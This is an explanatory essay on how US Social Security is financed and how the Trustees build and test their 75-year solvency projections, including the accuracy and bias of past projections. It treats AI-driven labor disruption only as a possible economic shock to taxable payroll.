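# What long-range pension projections teach about planning for AI-driven labor disruption

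## How a public pension is financed and how its solvency is measured

A public pension is an income that a government pays to retired people and, in many countries, to people who cannot work because of a disability and to the families of workers who have died. Most public pensions are pay-as-you-go, meaning that this year's contributions pay for this year's pensions. Workers pay for today's pensioners and rely on later workers to do the same for them. The alternative is prefunding, which means collecting and investing money before the costs it will cover arise.

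Such a system's finances depend on how many people will be working decades from now and what they will earn, so governments publish long-range projections of them. The United States has one of the longest series. A Board of Trustees oversees Social Security, the federal program of retirement, survivor and disability benefits, and must report to Congress on its finances every year. Four of the six trustees are senior officials, including the Treasury secretary, and the two seats for members of the public have been empty since July 2015. The board's Trustees Report contains projections for the next 10 years and the next 75, and the longer period covers the remaining lifetime of nearly everyone now in the program. The 86th report, *The 2026 Annual Report of the Board of Trustees*, came out in June 2026.

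### Where the money comes from

Most of Social Security's income comes from a 12.4 percent payroll tax. Employees and employers each pay 6.2 percent of wages, and the self-employed pay the full 12.4 percent. The tax applies only to earnings up to a cap, which is $184,500 in 2026 and usually rises each year with the average wage. According to the Social Security Administration's *Automatic Determinations*, a worker earning at or above the cap pays $11,439 for the year, and the employer pays the same. Taxable payroll, the total earnings subject to the tax, was $10.56 trillion in 2025, or about 34 percent of gross domestic product (GDP).

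The payroll tax supplied 91.3 percent of Social Security's income in 2025. Another 4.0 percent came from the program's share of the income tax that better-off beneficiaries pay on part of their benefits. The remaining 4.8 percent was interest.

Social Security earns interest because it holds reserves, unlike a pure pay-as-you-go system. Its tax income exceeded its cost in every year from 1984 to 2009, according to yearly figures in the Social Security and Medicare Trustees' *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026). It lent the surplus to the Treasury in exchange for government bonds, which it holds in accounts that the law calls trust funds. These reserves peaked at $2.91 trillion in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing *Social Security* (2026). By the end of 2025 they had fallen to $2.56 trillion. To spend the reserves, the program redeems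 the bonds, and the Treasury has to raise the cash through taxes or new borrowing.

Social Security has two trust funds. The Old-Age and Survivors Insurance fund, called the retirement fund here, pays retirees and survivors and receives 10.6 points of the 12.4 percent tax. The Disability Insurance fund receives the other 1.8 points. Neither fund may pay the other's benefits, and merging them would take a new law. Analysts still add the two together, under the label OASDI, to describe the program as a whole. This assumes that Congress would let one fund draw on the other. That is plausible, since Congress shifted part of the tax between the funds in 1994 and again for 2016 to 2018, but the combined depletion date has no legal effect under current law.

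### The yardsticks

The Trustees express most results as percentages of taxable payroll, which readers can compare directly with the 12.4 percent payroll tax. Dollar figures for 2085 are hard to interpret because prices and wages will be several times higher by then.

A pension program's cost rate is its cost for the year divided by taxable payroll. Its income rate is its income for the year, excluding interest, divided by the same payroll. In 2025 Social Security cost $1,609.5 billion, a cost rate of 15.24 percent. The payroll tax and the tax on benefits raised $1,380.4 billion, an income rate of 13.07 percent. The annual balance is the income rate minus the cost rate, which was −2.17 percent of payroll, a gap of about $229 billion. Interest covered $69 billion of the gap, and the program drew the other $160 billion from its reserves.

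The trust fund ratio is the reserves at the start of a year as a percentage of that year's cost. For the combined funds it was 151 percent at the beginning of 2026, enough to pay about 18 months of benefits with no income. The Trustees regard 100 percent as the minimum for the next ten years. When the ratio reaches zero, a point called reserve depletion, the fund can pay out only what comes in.

To assess the long run, the Trustees add up income and cost over a 75-year valuation period, which moves forward one year with each report. They convert every future amount to its present value, its worth today after allowing for interest. Over 2026 to 2100, cost exceeds the opening reserves plus all tax income by $29.3 trillion in present value. Taxable payroll over the same years has a present value of $690.4 trillion, so the gap is 4.24 percent of payroll. The actuarial balance is −4.42 percent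 because it also includes the amount needed to end the period with a full year's cost in reserve.

The actuarial balance is roughly the size of the immediate, permanent tax increase needed to balance the program's finances over 75 years. The Trustees calculate that raising the payroll tax from 12.40 to 16.65 percent in January 2026 would keep the combined program solvent, meaning able to pay benefits in full and on time, through 2100. The projected annual deficit is 2.45 percent of payroll in 2026 and 6.57 percent in 2100, so a tax increase based on the 75-year average would raise too much at first and too little at the end.

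### Deficit, depletion, bankruptcy

Public discussion often runs together a yearly cash deficit, the depletion of reserves and bankruptcy.

A public pension runs a cash deficit when its cost in a single year exceeds its income excluding interest. Social Security has run one every year since 2010, and since 2021 its cost has exceeded its total income, including interest. It paid full benefits throughout because its reserves made up the difference. The program also ran cash deficits from 1973 through 1983, before its long run of surpluses. Drawing on a reserve when spending exceeds current income is normal, and it becomes a problem only when nothing is going to refill the reserve.

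The law does not allow Social Security to borrow or to pay out more than it has, so once its reserves are depleted, payments must shrink to the level of income. For 2034 the Trustees project a combined income rate of 13.14 percent and a cost rate of 15.74 percent. Dividing the first by the second shows that the program could still pay 83 percent of scheduled benefits (those due under current law).

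Bankruptcy is a court procedure for debtors who cannot pay their creditors, and no such procedure exists for Social Security. The American Action Forum, a think tank, says in its press release *Highlights of the 2026 Social Security and Medicare Trustees Reports* (2026) that Medicare's hospital insurance trust fund will go bankrupt by 2033, resulting in an 11 percent benefit cut. The National Committee to Preserve Social Security and Medicare, an advocacy group, rejects both "broke" and "going bankrupt" as descriptions of Social Security in its *Highlights of the 2026 Report* (2026). The committee is right about the wording, since payroll taxes keep coming in, but a sudden cut in benefits of about a fifth would still be severe for people who live mainly on their pension.

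### Why the cost rate rises

One formula explains most of what the long-range projections contain:

cost rate = (beneficiaries × average benefit) ÷ (covered workers × average taxable earnings)

A covered worker is anyone who earned wages subject to the tax at some time in the year. The top line is total cost and the bottom line is taxable payroll, so the formula is true by definition. It becomes useful once its terms change places:

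cost rate = (beneficiaries ÷ covered workers) × (average benefit ÷ average taxable earnings)

The first ratio depends mostly on demography. The second reflects how generous pensions are relative to taxable pay.

In 2025 Social Security had 69.8 million beneficiaries and 184.7 million covered workers, or 37.8 beneficiaries per 100 workers. Total cost, including the program's small administrative costs, was about $23,060 per beneficiary, and taxable payroll was about $57,200 per worker. The average benefit was therefore 40.3 percent of average taxable earnings. Multiplying 0.378 by 0.403 gives 0.152, consistent with the Trustees' reported cost of 15.24 percent of taxable payroll.

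The Trustees project 54 beneficiaries per 100 workers in 2085. If the average benefit stayed at 40.3 percent of average taxable earnings, the cost rate would be 21.7 percent. They project 20.45 percent, which implies that the average benefit falls to about 38 percent of average taxable earnings.

| | 2025 | 2085 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficiaries | 69.8 million | 105.5 million |
| Covered workers | 184.7 million | 196.1 million |
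| Beneficiaries per 100 workers | 38 | 54 |
| Average benefit as a share of average taxable earnings | 40.3% | 38.0% |
| Cost rate | 15.24% | 20.45% |
| Income rate | 13.07% | 13.47% |

The slippage is probably due in part to how benefits grow. A new retiree's first pension reflects the general level of wages, but afterwards it rises only with consumer prices, so where wages outpace prices, the oldest pensioners fall steadily behind people still at work. This effect is small compared with the demographic one. Over these 60 years, the number of beneficiaries grows by 51 percent and the number of workers by 6 percent.

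The Social Security Trustees report 3.4 workers for each beneficiary in 2000 and 2.65 in 2025, and they project 1.86 for 2085. The ratio stayed between 3.2 and 3.4 from 1974 to 2008. It then began to fall, first because of the recession of 2007 to 2009 and later because the large generation born after the Second World War was retiring and smaller generations were replacing it at work. Income has no matching trend. The law fixes the payroll tax at 12.4 percent, and the income rate rises slowly only because income tax on benefits grows.

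### Where the program stands in 2026

The Trustees base their headline results on their intermediate assumptions, which are their best estimate of future births, deaths, immigration, wages and other factors.

| | Retirement fund | Disability fund | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves, end of 2025 | $2,338 billion | $223 billion | $2,561 billion |
| Trust fund ratio, start of 2026 | 153% | 132% | 151% |
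| Reserve depletion | Late 2032 | None through 2100 | Third quarter of 2034 |
| Scheduled benefits payable at depletion | 78% | No depletion | 83% |
| Scheduled benefits payable in 2100 | 62% | 100% | 65% |
| Actuarial balance, % of payroll | −4.55 | +0.13 | −4.42 |

The retirement fund accounts for the whole shortfall, and the disability fund is in slight surplus over the 75 years. The retirement fund's depletion date, the fourth quarter of 2032, is the one with legal force and is one quarter earlier than in the 2025 report.

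The combined actuarial deficit grew from 3.82 to 4.42 percent of payroll in a single year, but the combined depletion date did not move, so anyone following only that date would have missed the change. The largest cause of the wider deficit was a lower assumption about births, 1.75 children per woman in the long run instead of 1.90. Children born in the late 2020s would not be paying payroll tax by 2034, so having fewer of them hardly affects the depletion date, but it lowers payroll tax revenue in every year from the 2040s onward. Lower expected immigration also added to the deficit, as did a 2025 tax law that reduces the income tax beneficiaries pay on their benefits. Faster expected growth in earnings over the next ten years offset a little of the increase.

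The Trustees also calculate how delay would increase the changes needed. An immediate 25.2 percent cut in benefits for all current and future recipients would keep the combined program solvent for 75 years. If Congress waited until 2034, it would have to cut benefits by 28.5 percent or raise the payroll tax to 17.30 percent.

Social Security's dependence on wages matters for anyone planning for artificial intelligence (AI). More than nine-tenths of its income comes from a tax on pay, and if AI systems took over a large part of paid work, taxable payroll would shrink while the number of pensioners did not. Outsiders can also check the program's projections, which is seldom possible with forecasts about AI. The Trustees have published figures that can be checked in this way since the early 1940s. For 2025 they projected that reserves would fall by $181.4 billion, and the actual fall was $160.2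 billion. Cost was within $1 billion of the projection, while income was $22 billion higher than expected. In June 2026 the Trustees projected an earnings cap of $190,200 for 2027, and the actual figure is $192,300, according to Resourceful Finance Pro's *SSA Bumps Up Social Security Taxable Wage Base For 2027* (2026). Such small errors over such short periods reveal little about a 75-year projection, but both were on the income side, where wages matter most.

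## How a 75-year projection is built

The Social Security Trustees project a cost rate for 2085, although nearly all of the people who will pay the payroll tax that year have not been born. The Social Security Administration's actuaries first project the population, then the number of workers, their pay, the tax on that pay and the resulting pensions. Each step uses the results of the one before, so a wrong assumption about births in the 2030s affects the projected finances of the 2080s.

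### From births to a depletion date

The projection in the Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) starts with today's population, broken down by age and sex. For each later year, the actuaries make everyone a year older, subtract deaths, and add births and net immigration (arrivals minus departures). The Trustees expect the fertility rate, the number of children an average woman would have over her lifetime at that year's birth rates, to reach 1.75 in 2050. They expect death rates, adjusted for the changing mix of ages, to fall by 0.73 percent a year from 2035 to 2100, and net immigration to average about 1.18 million people a year from 2036. The actuaries also had to judge which recent data to use, and they left 2020 to 2023 out of the figures behind their death-rate trends because the COVID-19 pandemic would have distorted them.

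The actuaries next estimate what share of the population is working or looking for work, by age, sex, marital status and whether people have children. These participation rates depend on education, disability, pension levels, the state of the economy and life expectancy. Because the Trustees expect people who live longer to work longer, they add 3.0 percent to the labor force of 2100. Even so, the labor force is projected to grow by only 0.1 percent a year after 2035, compared with more than 2.5 percent a year in the 1970s. The actuaries then subtract the unemployed, 4.5 percent of the labor force in the long run, to get the number of people employed.

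What these workers earn depends mainly on productivity, which the Trustees define as real GDP divided by all hours worked. They split the growth of average earnings into five parts. After 2035 the yearly changes under the intermediate assumptions are:

- productivity: +1.63 percent
- hours worked per week: −0.05 percent
- earnings as a share of total compensation: −0.09 percent
- the labor share, the part of national income paid to workers: no change
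- prices across the whole economy: +2.05 percent

Multiplying the growth factors, 1.0163 × 0.9995 × 0.9991 × 1.0205, gives 1.0357, which means wages grow by 3.57 percent a year before inflation. Consumer prices rise by 2.40 percent, so real wages (wages after inflation) grow by about 1.14 percent.

Real pay grows about half a percentage point a year more slowly than output per hour, even with a constant labor share. Most of the gap exists because consumer prices rise 0.35 percentage points a year faster than the prices of everything the economy produces. Some of the rest exists because employer health insurance and other untaxed benefits take a growing share of compensation. Under the intermediate assumptions, wages fall from 82.4 percent of employee compensation in 2025 to 76.4 percent in 2100.

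The payroll tax also doesn't apply to earnings above the cap. According to the Social Security Trustees, the taxable share of covered earnings fell from 88.6 percent in 1984 to 82.6 percent in 2000 because pay at the very top rose much faster than other pay. They project 82.5 percent for 2035. A shift of pay toward the highest earners can therefore shrink taxable payroll even when total wages don't fall.

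The cost projection starts from the same population. A worker generally needs 40 quarters of coverage, about ten years of work, to qualify for a retirement pension. In 2026 each $1,890 of earnings counts as one quarter, up to four a year. To estimate how many future retirees will qualify, the actuaries simulate 30,000 work histories for each sex and year of birth. They also estimate the age at which people will claim, which can be 62 or later. In their model, the share who claim at 62 depends on the employment rate at that age, so the job market affects cost as well as income.

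The law sets pensions by formula. The Social Security Administration restates a worker's past earnings at the wage level in the years near retirement and averages the highest 35 years into a monthly amount. For people who turn 62 in 2026, the monthly pension at the normal retirement age is 90 percent of the first $1,286 of that amount, 32 percent of the part from there to $7,749, and 15 percent of anything above. Someone who averaged $2,000 a month gets $1,386, or 69 percent of that average, while someone who averaged $6,000 gets $2,666, or 44 percent. Multiplying the number of beneficiaries of each type by their average pension and adding the results gives nearly all of the program's cost.

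In the last step, the actuaries calculate the reserves at the end of each year by adding tax income and interest to the opening reserves and subtracting cost. The depletion date is when the reserves reach zero. The interest rate now has little effect on that date because the reserves are small compared with yearly cost.

### Ultimate assumptions

Nobody can predict productivity growth in a year like 2071, so for each series the Trustees choose an "ultimate" value, a long-run figure that the series approaches and then stays at. Unemployment reaches its ultimate value in 2028, productivity growth in 2032, the real interest rate in 2043 and fertility in 2050. The projection includes no recessions after 2035, because the Trustees think complete economic cycles have little effect on the long-range result.

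They choose three values for each series, one for the intermediate set and one each for a low-cost and a high-cost set.

| Long-run value, 2026 report | Low-cost | Intermediate | High-cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children per woman | 2.10 | 1.75 | 1.40 |
| Yearly fall in death rates | 0.27% | 0.73% | 1.24% |
| Net immigration per year | 1.62 million | 1.18 million | 0.75 million |
| Productivity growth | 1.93% | 1.63% | 1.33% |
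| Labor share of GDP, from 2035 | 62.0% | 61.2% | 60.5% |
| Real wage growth | 1.74% | 1.14% | 0.53% |
| Unemployment | 3.5% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| Consumer price inflation | 3.0% | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Real interest rate | 2.8% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Taxable share of earnings, 2035 | 84.0% | 82.5% | 81.0% |

The Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026) describes how the Trustees combine history and judgment to set each assumption. The actuaries measure productivity growth from the peak of one economic cycle to the peak of a later one, so that a recession at either end does not distort the average. Business productivity outside farming grew by 1.88 percent a year from 1969 to 2019 and by 2.03 percent from 1959 to 2024, and the Trustees chose 2.00 percent. Statisticians measure the output of government and nonprofit bodies by its cost, because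 these bodies sell little of what they produce. The Trustees therefore assume zero productivity growth there, which lowers the average for the whole economy to 1.63 percent.

The unemployment assumption depends more on judgment. Unemployment averaged about 5.5 percent from 1969 to 2019, but the Trustees now assume a rate one percentage point lower, citing a structural change in the labor market.

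### One assumption followed to the end

The labor share is one economic assumption that affects the balance. The Trustees measure it as all employee compensation, including fringe benefits, plus the income of the self-employed, as a percentage of GDP. The Social Security Trustees' *2025 OASDI Trustees Report* (2025) lowered its long-run value from 62.8 to 61.2 percent, the only long-run economic assumption changed that year.

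If labor's share of GDP is 1.6 points lower, workers earn about 2.5 percent less from the same GDP. The Trustees phased in this change through slightly slower earnings growth over ten years, which left the level of earnings permanently lower. Taxable payroll falls along with earnings. Cost falls much more slowly, because only new pensions are tied to average wages. The cost rate therefore rises for some decades, then gradually falls back as pensions based on the lower wages replace the older ones.

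The Social Security Trustees calculate in the same report that this permanent 2.5 percent loss of earnings lowered the 75-year actuarial balance by 0.12 percent of payroll. The Social Security Fairness Act, which raised benefits for people with pensions from jobs outside the program, lowered it by 0.14 percent. The effect of the earnings loss is modest partly because the actuarial balance does not count smaller future pensions as a loss.

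The Social Security Trustees now project that the labor share will recover from an estimated 58.0 percent in 2025 to 61.2 percent by 2035, compared with an average of 62.1 percent from 1969 to 2019. The recovery accounts for about half a percentage point of the projected 1.76 percent annual real wage growth over the decade. The share rises to 60.5 percent even under the high-cost assumptions, so none of the three sets of assumptions keeps it at its current level. If the effect of the 2025 revision scales in proportion, a share that stayed at 58.0 percent would worsen the balance by roughly another 0.24 percent of payroll.

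### Which assumptions move the balance most

The Social Security Trustees also test assumptions one at a time. They move one assumption to its low-cost or high-cost value and keep the rest at their intermediate values. With every assumption at its intermediate value, the actuarial balance is −4.42 percent of payroll.

| Assumption changed | Balance at low-cost value | Balance at high-cost value | Difference |
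|---|---|---|---|
| Real wage growth | −3.27 | −5.61 | 2.34 |
| Fertility | −3.67 | −5.23 | 1.56 |
| Death rates | −3.76 | −5.20 | 1.44 |
| Net immigration | −4.00 | −4.86 | 0.86 |
| New disability awards | −4.08 | −4.75 | 0.67 |
| Real interest rate | −4.18 | −4.68 | 0.50 |
| Taxable share of earnings | −4.24 | −4.62 | 0.38 |
| Inflation | −4.28 | −4.57 | 0.29 |

Faster wage growth improves the balance because it raises taxable payroll immediately but pensions only gradually. Each extra 0.1 percentage point of real wage growth improves the balance by about 0.19 percent of payroll. Each extra 0.1 child per woman improves it by about 0.22 percent of payroll, and death rates that fall 0.1 percentage point a year faster worsen it by about 0.15 percent.

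A shock to pay would affect the program's finances within a few years, while a fall in births takes a generation to do so. Over the first 25 years, moving fertility from its high-cost to its low-cost value changes the balance by only 0.03 percent of payroll, compared with 1.45 percent for the same test on wages.

The ranking depends partly on how wide a range the Trustees allow for each assumption, and the ranges are open to dispute. The Washington Examiner's *Social Security outlook dimmed by still-optimistic fertility projections* (2026) reports that some experts find even the new assumed fertility rate of 1.75 too optimistic. If the rate stayed at its current level of about 1.6, the balance would be about 0.33 percent of payroll worse by the Trustees' rule of thumb. The Trustees publish no separate test for unemployment, participation or the labor share, the assumptions that a sharp fall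 in demand for workers would affect most directly.

### Projection, forecast and scenario

A projection is what follows from stated assumptions. A forecast is what someone expects to happen. A scenario is one possible course of events, with no probability attached.

The intermediate path uses the Trustees' best estimates of births, wages and interest, but it also assumes that Congress will leave the program alone, which almost nobody expects. It keeps the payroll tax at 12.4 percent through 2100 and counts full scheduled benefits as a cost even after the trust funds are depleted, when the program could not legally pay them. *Social Security Actuarial Status* (2026), a June 2026 presentation from the Social Security Administration, states that Congress must act, "as it always has". The projection could therefore turn out wrong even if its estimates of births and wages are correct.

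The Trustees depart from current law in one place. The law ties income tax brackets to prices, which would push more and more retirees into higher brackets as incomes grew. Congress has adjusted the brackets in the past, so the Trustees assume they will rise with average wages from the eleventh year.

The low-cost and high-cost paths are scenarios in which every assumption leans the same way, toward better program finances in the low-cost scenario and worse in the high-cost one. Assumptions that help the finances can be bad for people. For example, the low-cost scenario has the slowest fall in death rates. It also has the highest inflation, because higher prices raise wages and tax income immediately, while cost-of-living increases follow about a year later.

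| Result, 2026 report | Low-cost | Intermediate | High-cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuarial balance, % of payroll | −0.64 | −4.42 | −9.42 |
| Combined reserves run out | 2048 | 2034 | 2032 |
| Retirement fund runs out | 2035 | 2032 | 2031 |
| Beneficiaries per 100 workers, 2100 | 38 | 53 | 77 |

The retirement fund runs out within ten years under all three sets of assumptions, which is a stronger finding than the intermediate date alone. The range is otherwise hard to interpret because the Social Security Trustees call outcomes as good as the low-cost projection or as bad as the high-cost one unlikely, without giving a probability. The Congressional Research Service notes that the factors are unlikely to all move in one direction.

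The three sets also differ much more on demography than on work. The age-adjusted share of men in the labor force in 2100 is 70.5 percent in the low-cost set, 70.2 percent in the intermediate set and 69.7 percent in the high-cost set. The economic and demographic assumptions largely cancel out here, because a strong economy raises participation and shorter lives lower it. All three figures are higher than the actual 2024 rate of 68.8 percent, and the projected rates for women are also higher than their 2024 rate.

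### Five thousand simulated futures

Since 2003 the Trustees have also published simulations that attach probabilities to outcomes. For each of about a dozen variables, including fertility, immigration, inflation, real wages and unemployment, the actuaries write an equation that links each year's value to earlier values. They estimate the equations from historical data that go back 25 years for some variables and more than 100 for others. Then they add random shocks similar in size to past ones. Since 2021 they have also varied the long-run averages from one simulation to the next, because those averages are uncertain. They run the model 5,000 times and rank the results.

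In 95 percent of the 2026 simulations, the combined reserves ran out between 2032 and 2039. The median date was 2034 and the median actuarial balance was −4.38 percent, both very close to the intermediate projection. The range of dates is much narrower than the range between the high-cost and low-cost assumptions, mainly because the variables move largely independently in the simulations. A run of low births may coincide with fast wage growth, for example, and their effects offset each other.

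The agreement between the simulations and the intermediate projection does not independently confirm the projection, because the actuaries design each equation to reproduce the intermediate values when there are no random shocks. If those values are too optimistic, the whole distribution will be too optimistic as well.

The simulations also do not randomly vary participation rates or retirement ages. They do not include the labor share as a variable, so a fall in it could affect the results only through the equation for real wages. That equation reflects decades in which workers received around 60 percent of GDP. The Social Security Trustees warn that history suggests substantial shifts that the data behind the model do not fully reflect, and that the true range of uncertainty may be larger than the published one. The 95 percent range assumes that the future will vary about as much as the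 past did, so the effects of a rapid spread of AI through the labor market might fall outside it.

### Who chooses, and why 75 years

The Trustees choose the assumptions, and the actuaries advise them and run the models. Both public seats are empty, so four members of the serving administration make the choice. The law limits their freedom somewhat by requiring the agency's chief actuary to certify in each report that the assumptions and methods are reasonable. About every four years, the independent Social Security Advisory Board also convenes a panel of outside economists, demographers and actuaries. The panel publishes recommendations, which the Trustees may reject.

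These choices can matter more than a year of new data. A month before the 2026 report came out, a retirement finance blogger estimated an actuarial balance of −4.14 percent of payroll. The actual figure was 0.28 percentage points worse, and the blog post *2026 Trustees Report Issued* (2026) attributes most of the difference to new assumptions.

The law requires projections for only five years ahead. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 75-year period dates from 1965, when an advisory council recommended it because it would generally cover the years in which workers then in the program could expect to draw benefits. Stephen Goss, later the agency's chief actuary, gave another reason: a change in pension law takes decades to have its full effect, and a shorter period would hide part of that effect.

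With a fixed period, however, each new report drops a year with a fairly small deficit and adds a distant one with a large deficit. Adding 2100 worsened the balance in the 2026 report by 0.07 percent of payroll before anything else changed. The Trustees therefore also calculate the deficit with no end date, which is 5.7 percent of payroll.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that gives Congress budget estimates, makes its own long-range projections of Social Security. Its model simulates the family, work, earnings and retirement of each person in a representative sample, whereas the Trustees' actuaries mostly project groups defined by age and sex. In CBO's projections, growing federal debt also reduces investment and wages and raises interest rates. The Trustees assume a sustainable fiscal policy when they set their interest rate, though current law does not guarantee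 one.

CBO also expects fewer births than the Trustees do. The Trustees' old fertility rate of 1.90 was about 30 percent above CBO's figure for 2100, and 1.75 is still about 20 percent above it.

The two sets of projections are nevertheless close on timing. CBO expects the retirement fund to run out in fiscal year 2032 and the combined funds in 2033, a year before the Trustees' date, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026). After the retirement fund runs out, CBO expects an average benefit cut of 28 percent, while the Trustees expect 22 percent. Part of the gap may come from CBO averaging over several years while the Trustees give the cut at depletion. Fertility cannot explain much of the gap this early in the period, so the rest probably comes from different assumptions about earnings, prices or immigration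 over the next ten years.

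## How accurate the projections proved

The accuracy of a pension projection depends on the figure and how far ahead it is projected. The Social Security Trustees can project next year's cost to within 1 percent and still miss the reserves 20 years later by a wide margin. The kind of error also matters. Random errors tend to cancel over the years, but bias pushes errors in one direction, so people who rely on the projections keep making the same mistake. Overconfidence makes the published range too narrow, so outcomes fall outside it more often than readers would expect.

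### Errors by quantity and distance

In 2023 the Congressional Research Service compared the intermediate projections in the Trustees Reports since 1983 with what later happened. The table gives the average size of the errors in percent, ignoring their direction, so it cannot show whether the projections tended to be too high or too low.

| Years ahead | Income rate | Cost rate | Covered workers per beneficiary | Trust fund ratio | Cost-rate projections tested |
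|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 40 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 13.5 | 36 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 6.1 | 22.4 | 31 |
| 15 | 2.1 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 39.6 | 14 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 40.2 | 9 |

The income rate seems the easiest to project, mostly because the law fixes the main tax as a share of payroll. If wages fell by a fifth, tax revenue and payroll would fall together and the income rate would barely move. The cost rate would jump from 15.2 to about 19 percent because the same pensions would be divided by a smaller payroll. The small errors in the income column are therefore little evidence of how well the Trustees predict revenue in dollars.

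Most of the error in the cost rate builds up within five years. The dip at 15 years probably comes from the sample, which shrinks from 31 projections at ten years to 14 at 15. Many older reports gave yearly figures for only the first ten years and then one every five years. The Congressional Research Service had nine projections to test at 20 years and no more than two from 29 years on. The nine are not independent, since reports published a year apart share most of their data and fail to predict the same recessions. The first 75-year projection dates from 1965, so none can be checked in full until about 2040. The test also starts too late to include the 1970s, when the projections failed within a few years.

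Some of the error comes from changes in the law rather than poor forecasting, because the Trustees base their projections on current law. In 1986, for example, Congress allowed cost-of-living increases below 3 percent, which the old rules had prohibited. By 2023, this change had given pensioners 21 increases they would not otherwise have received.

### Why reserves are harder to project than rates

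Reserves change each year by the difference between income and cost. Both are large and the difference is small, so a small percentage error in either one becomes a large percentage error in the difference. In 2025, income was 1.5 percent higher than the Trustees had projected, so reserves fell by 12 percent less than projected.

Past errors also accumulate in the reserves. Suppose the Trustees project an income rate of 13 percent and a cost rate of 12 percent for the next ten years, and the cost rate turns out to be 12.5 percent. The projected cost is only 4 percent too low, but the yearly surplus is half of what they expected. After ten years, leaving out interest and growth, the fund is short by 5 percent of one year's payroll. That shortfall equals 40 percent of a year's cost, so it lowers the trust fund ratio by 40 points.

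The result depends heavily on whether the errors have the same sign. If the yearly errors of 0.5 points were random, they would partly cancel, and the typical total after ten years would be 0.5 × √10, or about 1.6 percent of payroll. The trust fund ratio would be off by about 13 points. A bias of the same size, though too small to notice in any single year, can produce an error about three times as large in a ten-year reserve projection.

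The longest test in the Congressional Research Service's data compares a projection from the early 1980s with the actual results for 2020. The projected cost rate was off by 1.43 percentage points, or 10 percent. The agency's figures imply that the same projection put the trust fund ratio at about 538 percent, while the actual ratio was 262 percent.

### A bias after 2000

Kashin, King and Soneji published the first systematic check of the projections against outcomes in *Systematic Bias and Nontransparency in US Social Security Administration Forecasts* (2015). They collected the projected cost rates, annual balances and trust fund ratios from the 1978 to 2013 reports and subtracted the actual value from the intermediate projection for each horizon from one to ten years ahead. They kept the sign of each error, so they could see whether the projections tended to be too high or too low.

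Until about 2000, the errors went in both directions. In later reports, the Trustees increasingly projected costs that were too low and reserves that were too high. Congress and the public would have concluded from these reports that the program was in better shape than it was.

Kashin and colleagues made the same comparison for life expectancy, starting with the 1982 report. Pensioners who live longer draw benefits for longer, so underestimating life expectancy makes the program's finances look better than they are. Every report from 1982 to 2010 underestimated men's life expectancy in 2010. In 2005 the Trustees expected a man aged 65 in 2010 to live another 16.6 years, but the actual figure was 17.9 years. The researchers estimate that this 1.3-year underestimate meant about 151,000 more male beneficiaries than expected.

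They also tested whether the range between the low-cost and high-cost assumptions contained the outcome. For men's life expectancy at 65 in 2010, only one of 29 ranges did. All 29 ranges projected the same number, however, so this is effectively a single test. In a more convincing check that covered life expectancy at birth and at 65 for both men and women, almost every range published since 2000 missed the outcome.

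The Trustees say only that the program's cost is unlikely to fall outside the range, and they make no such claim about the individual assumptions. But many of the larger errors in the cost rate also fell outside the range, so the Trustees were overconfident about cost too.

### How much the recession explains

Charles Blahous, one of the two public trustees when the study appeared, accepted the facts but disputed what they meant in *The Social Security Trustees' Respectable Projection Record (Part 1)*. He attributed the errors after 2000 mainly to the recession that began in December 2007. Payroll tax revenue, interest and the tax on benefits all fell well short of the projections, while spending in dollars stayed close to them. He argued that forecasters should be judged against others who had the same information, and in his comparison CBO's errors before the recession were larger than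 the trustees'.

The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear, because Kashin and colleagues measured cost as a share of taxable payroll and Blahous measured it in dollars. When payroll falls below its projected level, the cost rate rises above its projection even if the projection of dollar costs is correct. A sudden loss of earnings could therefore by itself produce much of the bias in the cost rate. That loss is also the part of this record closest to a sharp fall in demand for labor, and neither the Trustees nor CBO predicted it.

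The recession does not explain the errors in life expectancy, a possibility that Kashin and colleagues tested. Death rates tend to fall when unemployment rises, partly because fewer people die in road accidents. Earlier research estimated that they fall by about 0.5 percent for each percentage point that unemployment rises. Unemployment rose by 4.6 points, so death rates should have fallen by about 2.3 percent. The errors in the 2010 report corresponded to a fall of 5.2 percent for men and 7.6 percent for women. The underestimates also began years before the recession and did not jump when it arrived.

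The spending projections were slightly less accurate than Blahous suggested. In *Critiques of the Social Security Trustees Report* (2015), Warshawsky, a former assistant Treasury secretary who helped prepare the reports, checked the one-year-ahead projections of each fund's spending from 1984 to 2013. He found that from 2000 on, through two recessions and two recoveries, they consistently underestimated spending, by as much as 3.4 percent for the retirement fund and 5.7 percent for the disability fund. These errors are small compared with the loss of revenue after 2008, but because they run in the same direction, their effect on the reserves accumulates.

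A more recent comparison with CBO found neither body's projections clearly better. The comparison, a 2023 article by Warshawsky cited by the Congressional Research Service, covered three-year and five-year projections made between 2011 and 2021. CBO's review of its Social Security spending projections found that they were more often too high than too low, mainly because CBO had misjudged future cost-of-living increases.

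### Turning points in death rates

The Social Security Administration's chief actuary, Stephen Goss, and four colleagues published their own account of the mortality errors in May 2015. They argued that death rates among older people alternate between periods of fast and slow decline, and that nobody can recognize a turning point until well after it has passed.

| Period | Average yearly fall in death rates at 65 and over |
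|---|---|
| 1954–1968 | 0.02% |
| 1968–1982 | 1.86% |
| 1982–1999 | 0.25% |
| 1999–2010 | 1.62% |

The actuaries' data end about four years before each report comes out, and their near-term projections mostly extend the recent trend. In the 1980s they therefore still projected the rapid gains in life expectancy of the 1970s, and their estimates were too high, especially for women. After 1999 they projected slow gains while death rates were falling quickly.

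This explains how the errors began better than why they lasted. Kashin and colleagues pointed out that the change was clear after a few years of unexpected declines. The Social Security Advisory Board's panels of outside experts had also been recommending since 1999 that the projections assume faster gains in life expectancy.

Goss and his colleagues also objected to Kashin and colleagues' use of the Human Mortality Database, which combines state death records with census population estimates. The actuaries use Medicare enrollment records, which cover both deaths and living people and require proof of age. Between 1982 and 2010, life expectancy at 65 rose by 0.4 years more in the database than in the Medicare records. That difference could account for less than a third of the 1.3-year miss in the 2005 report. Kashin and colleagues had already repeated their analysis with the agency's data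 and found no important differences.

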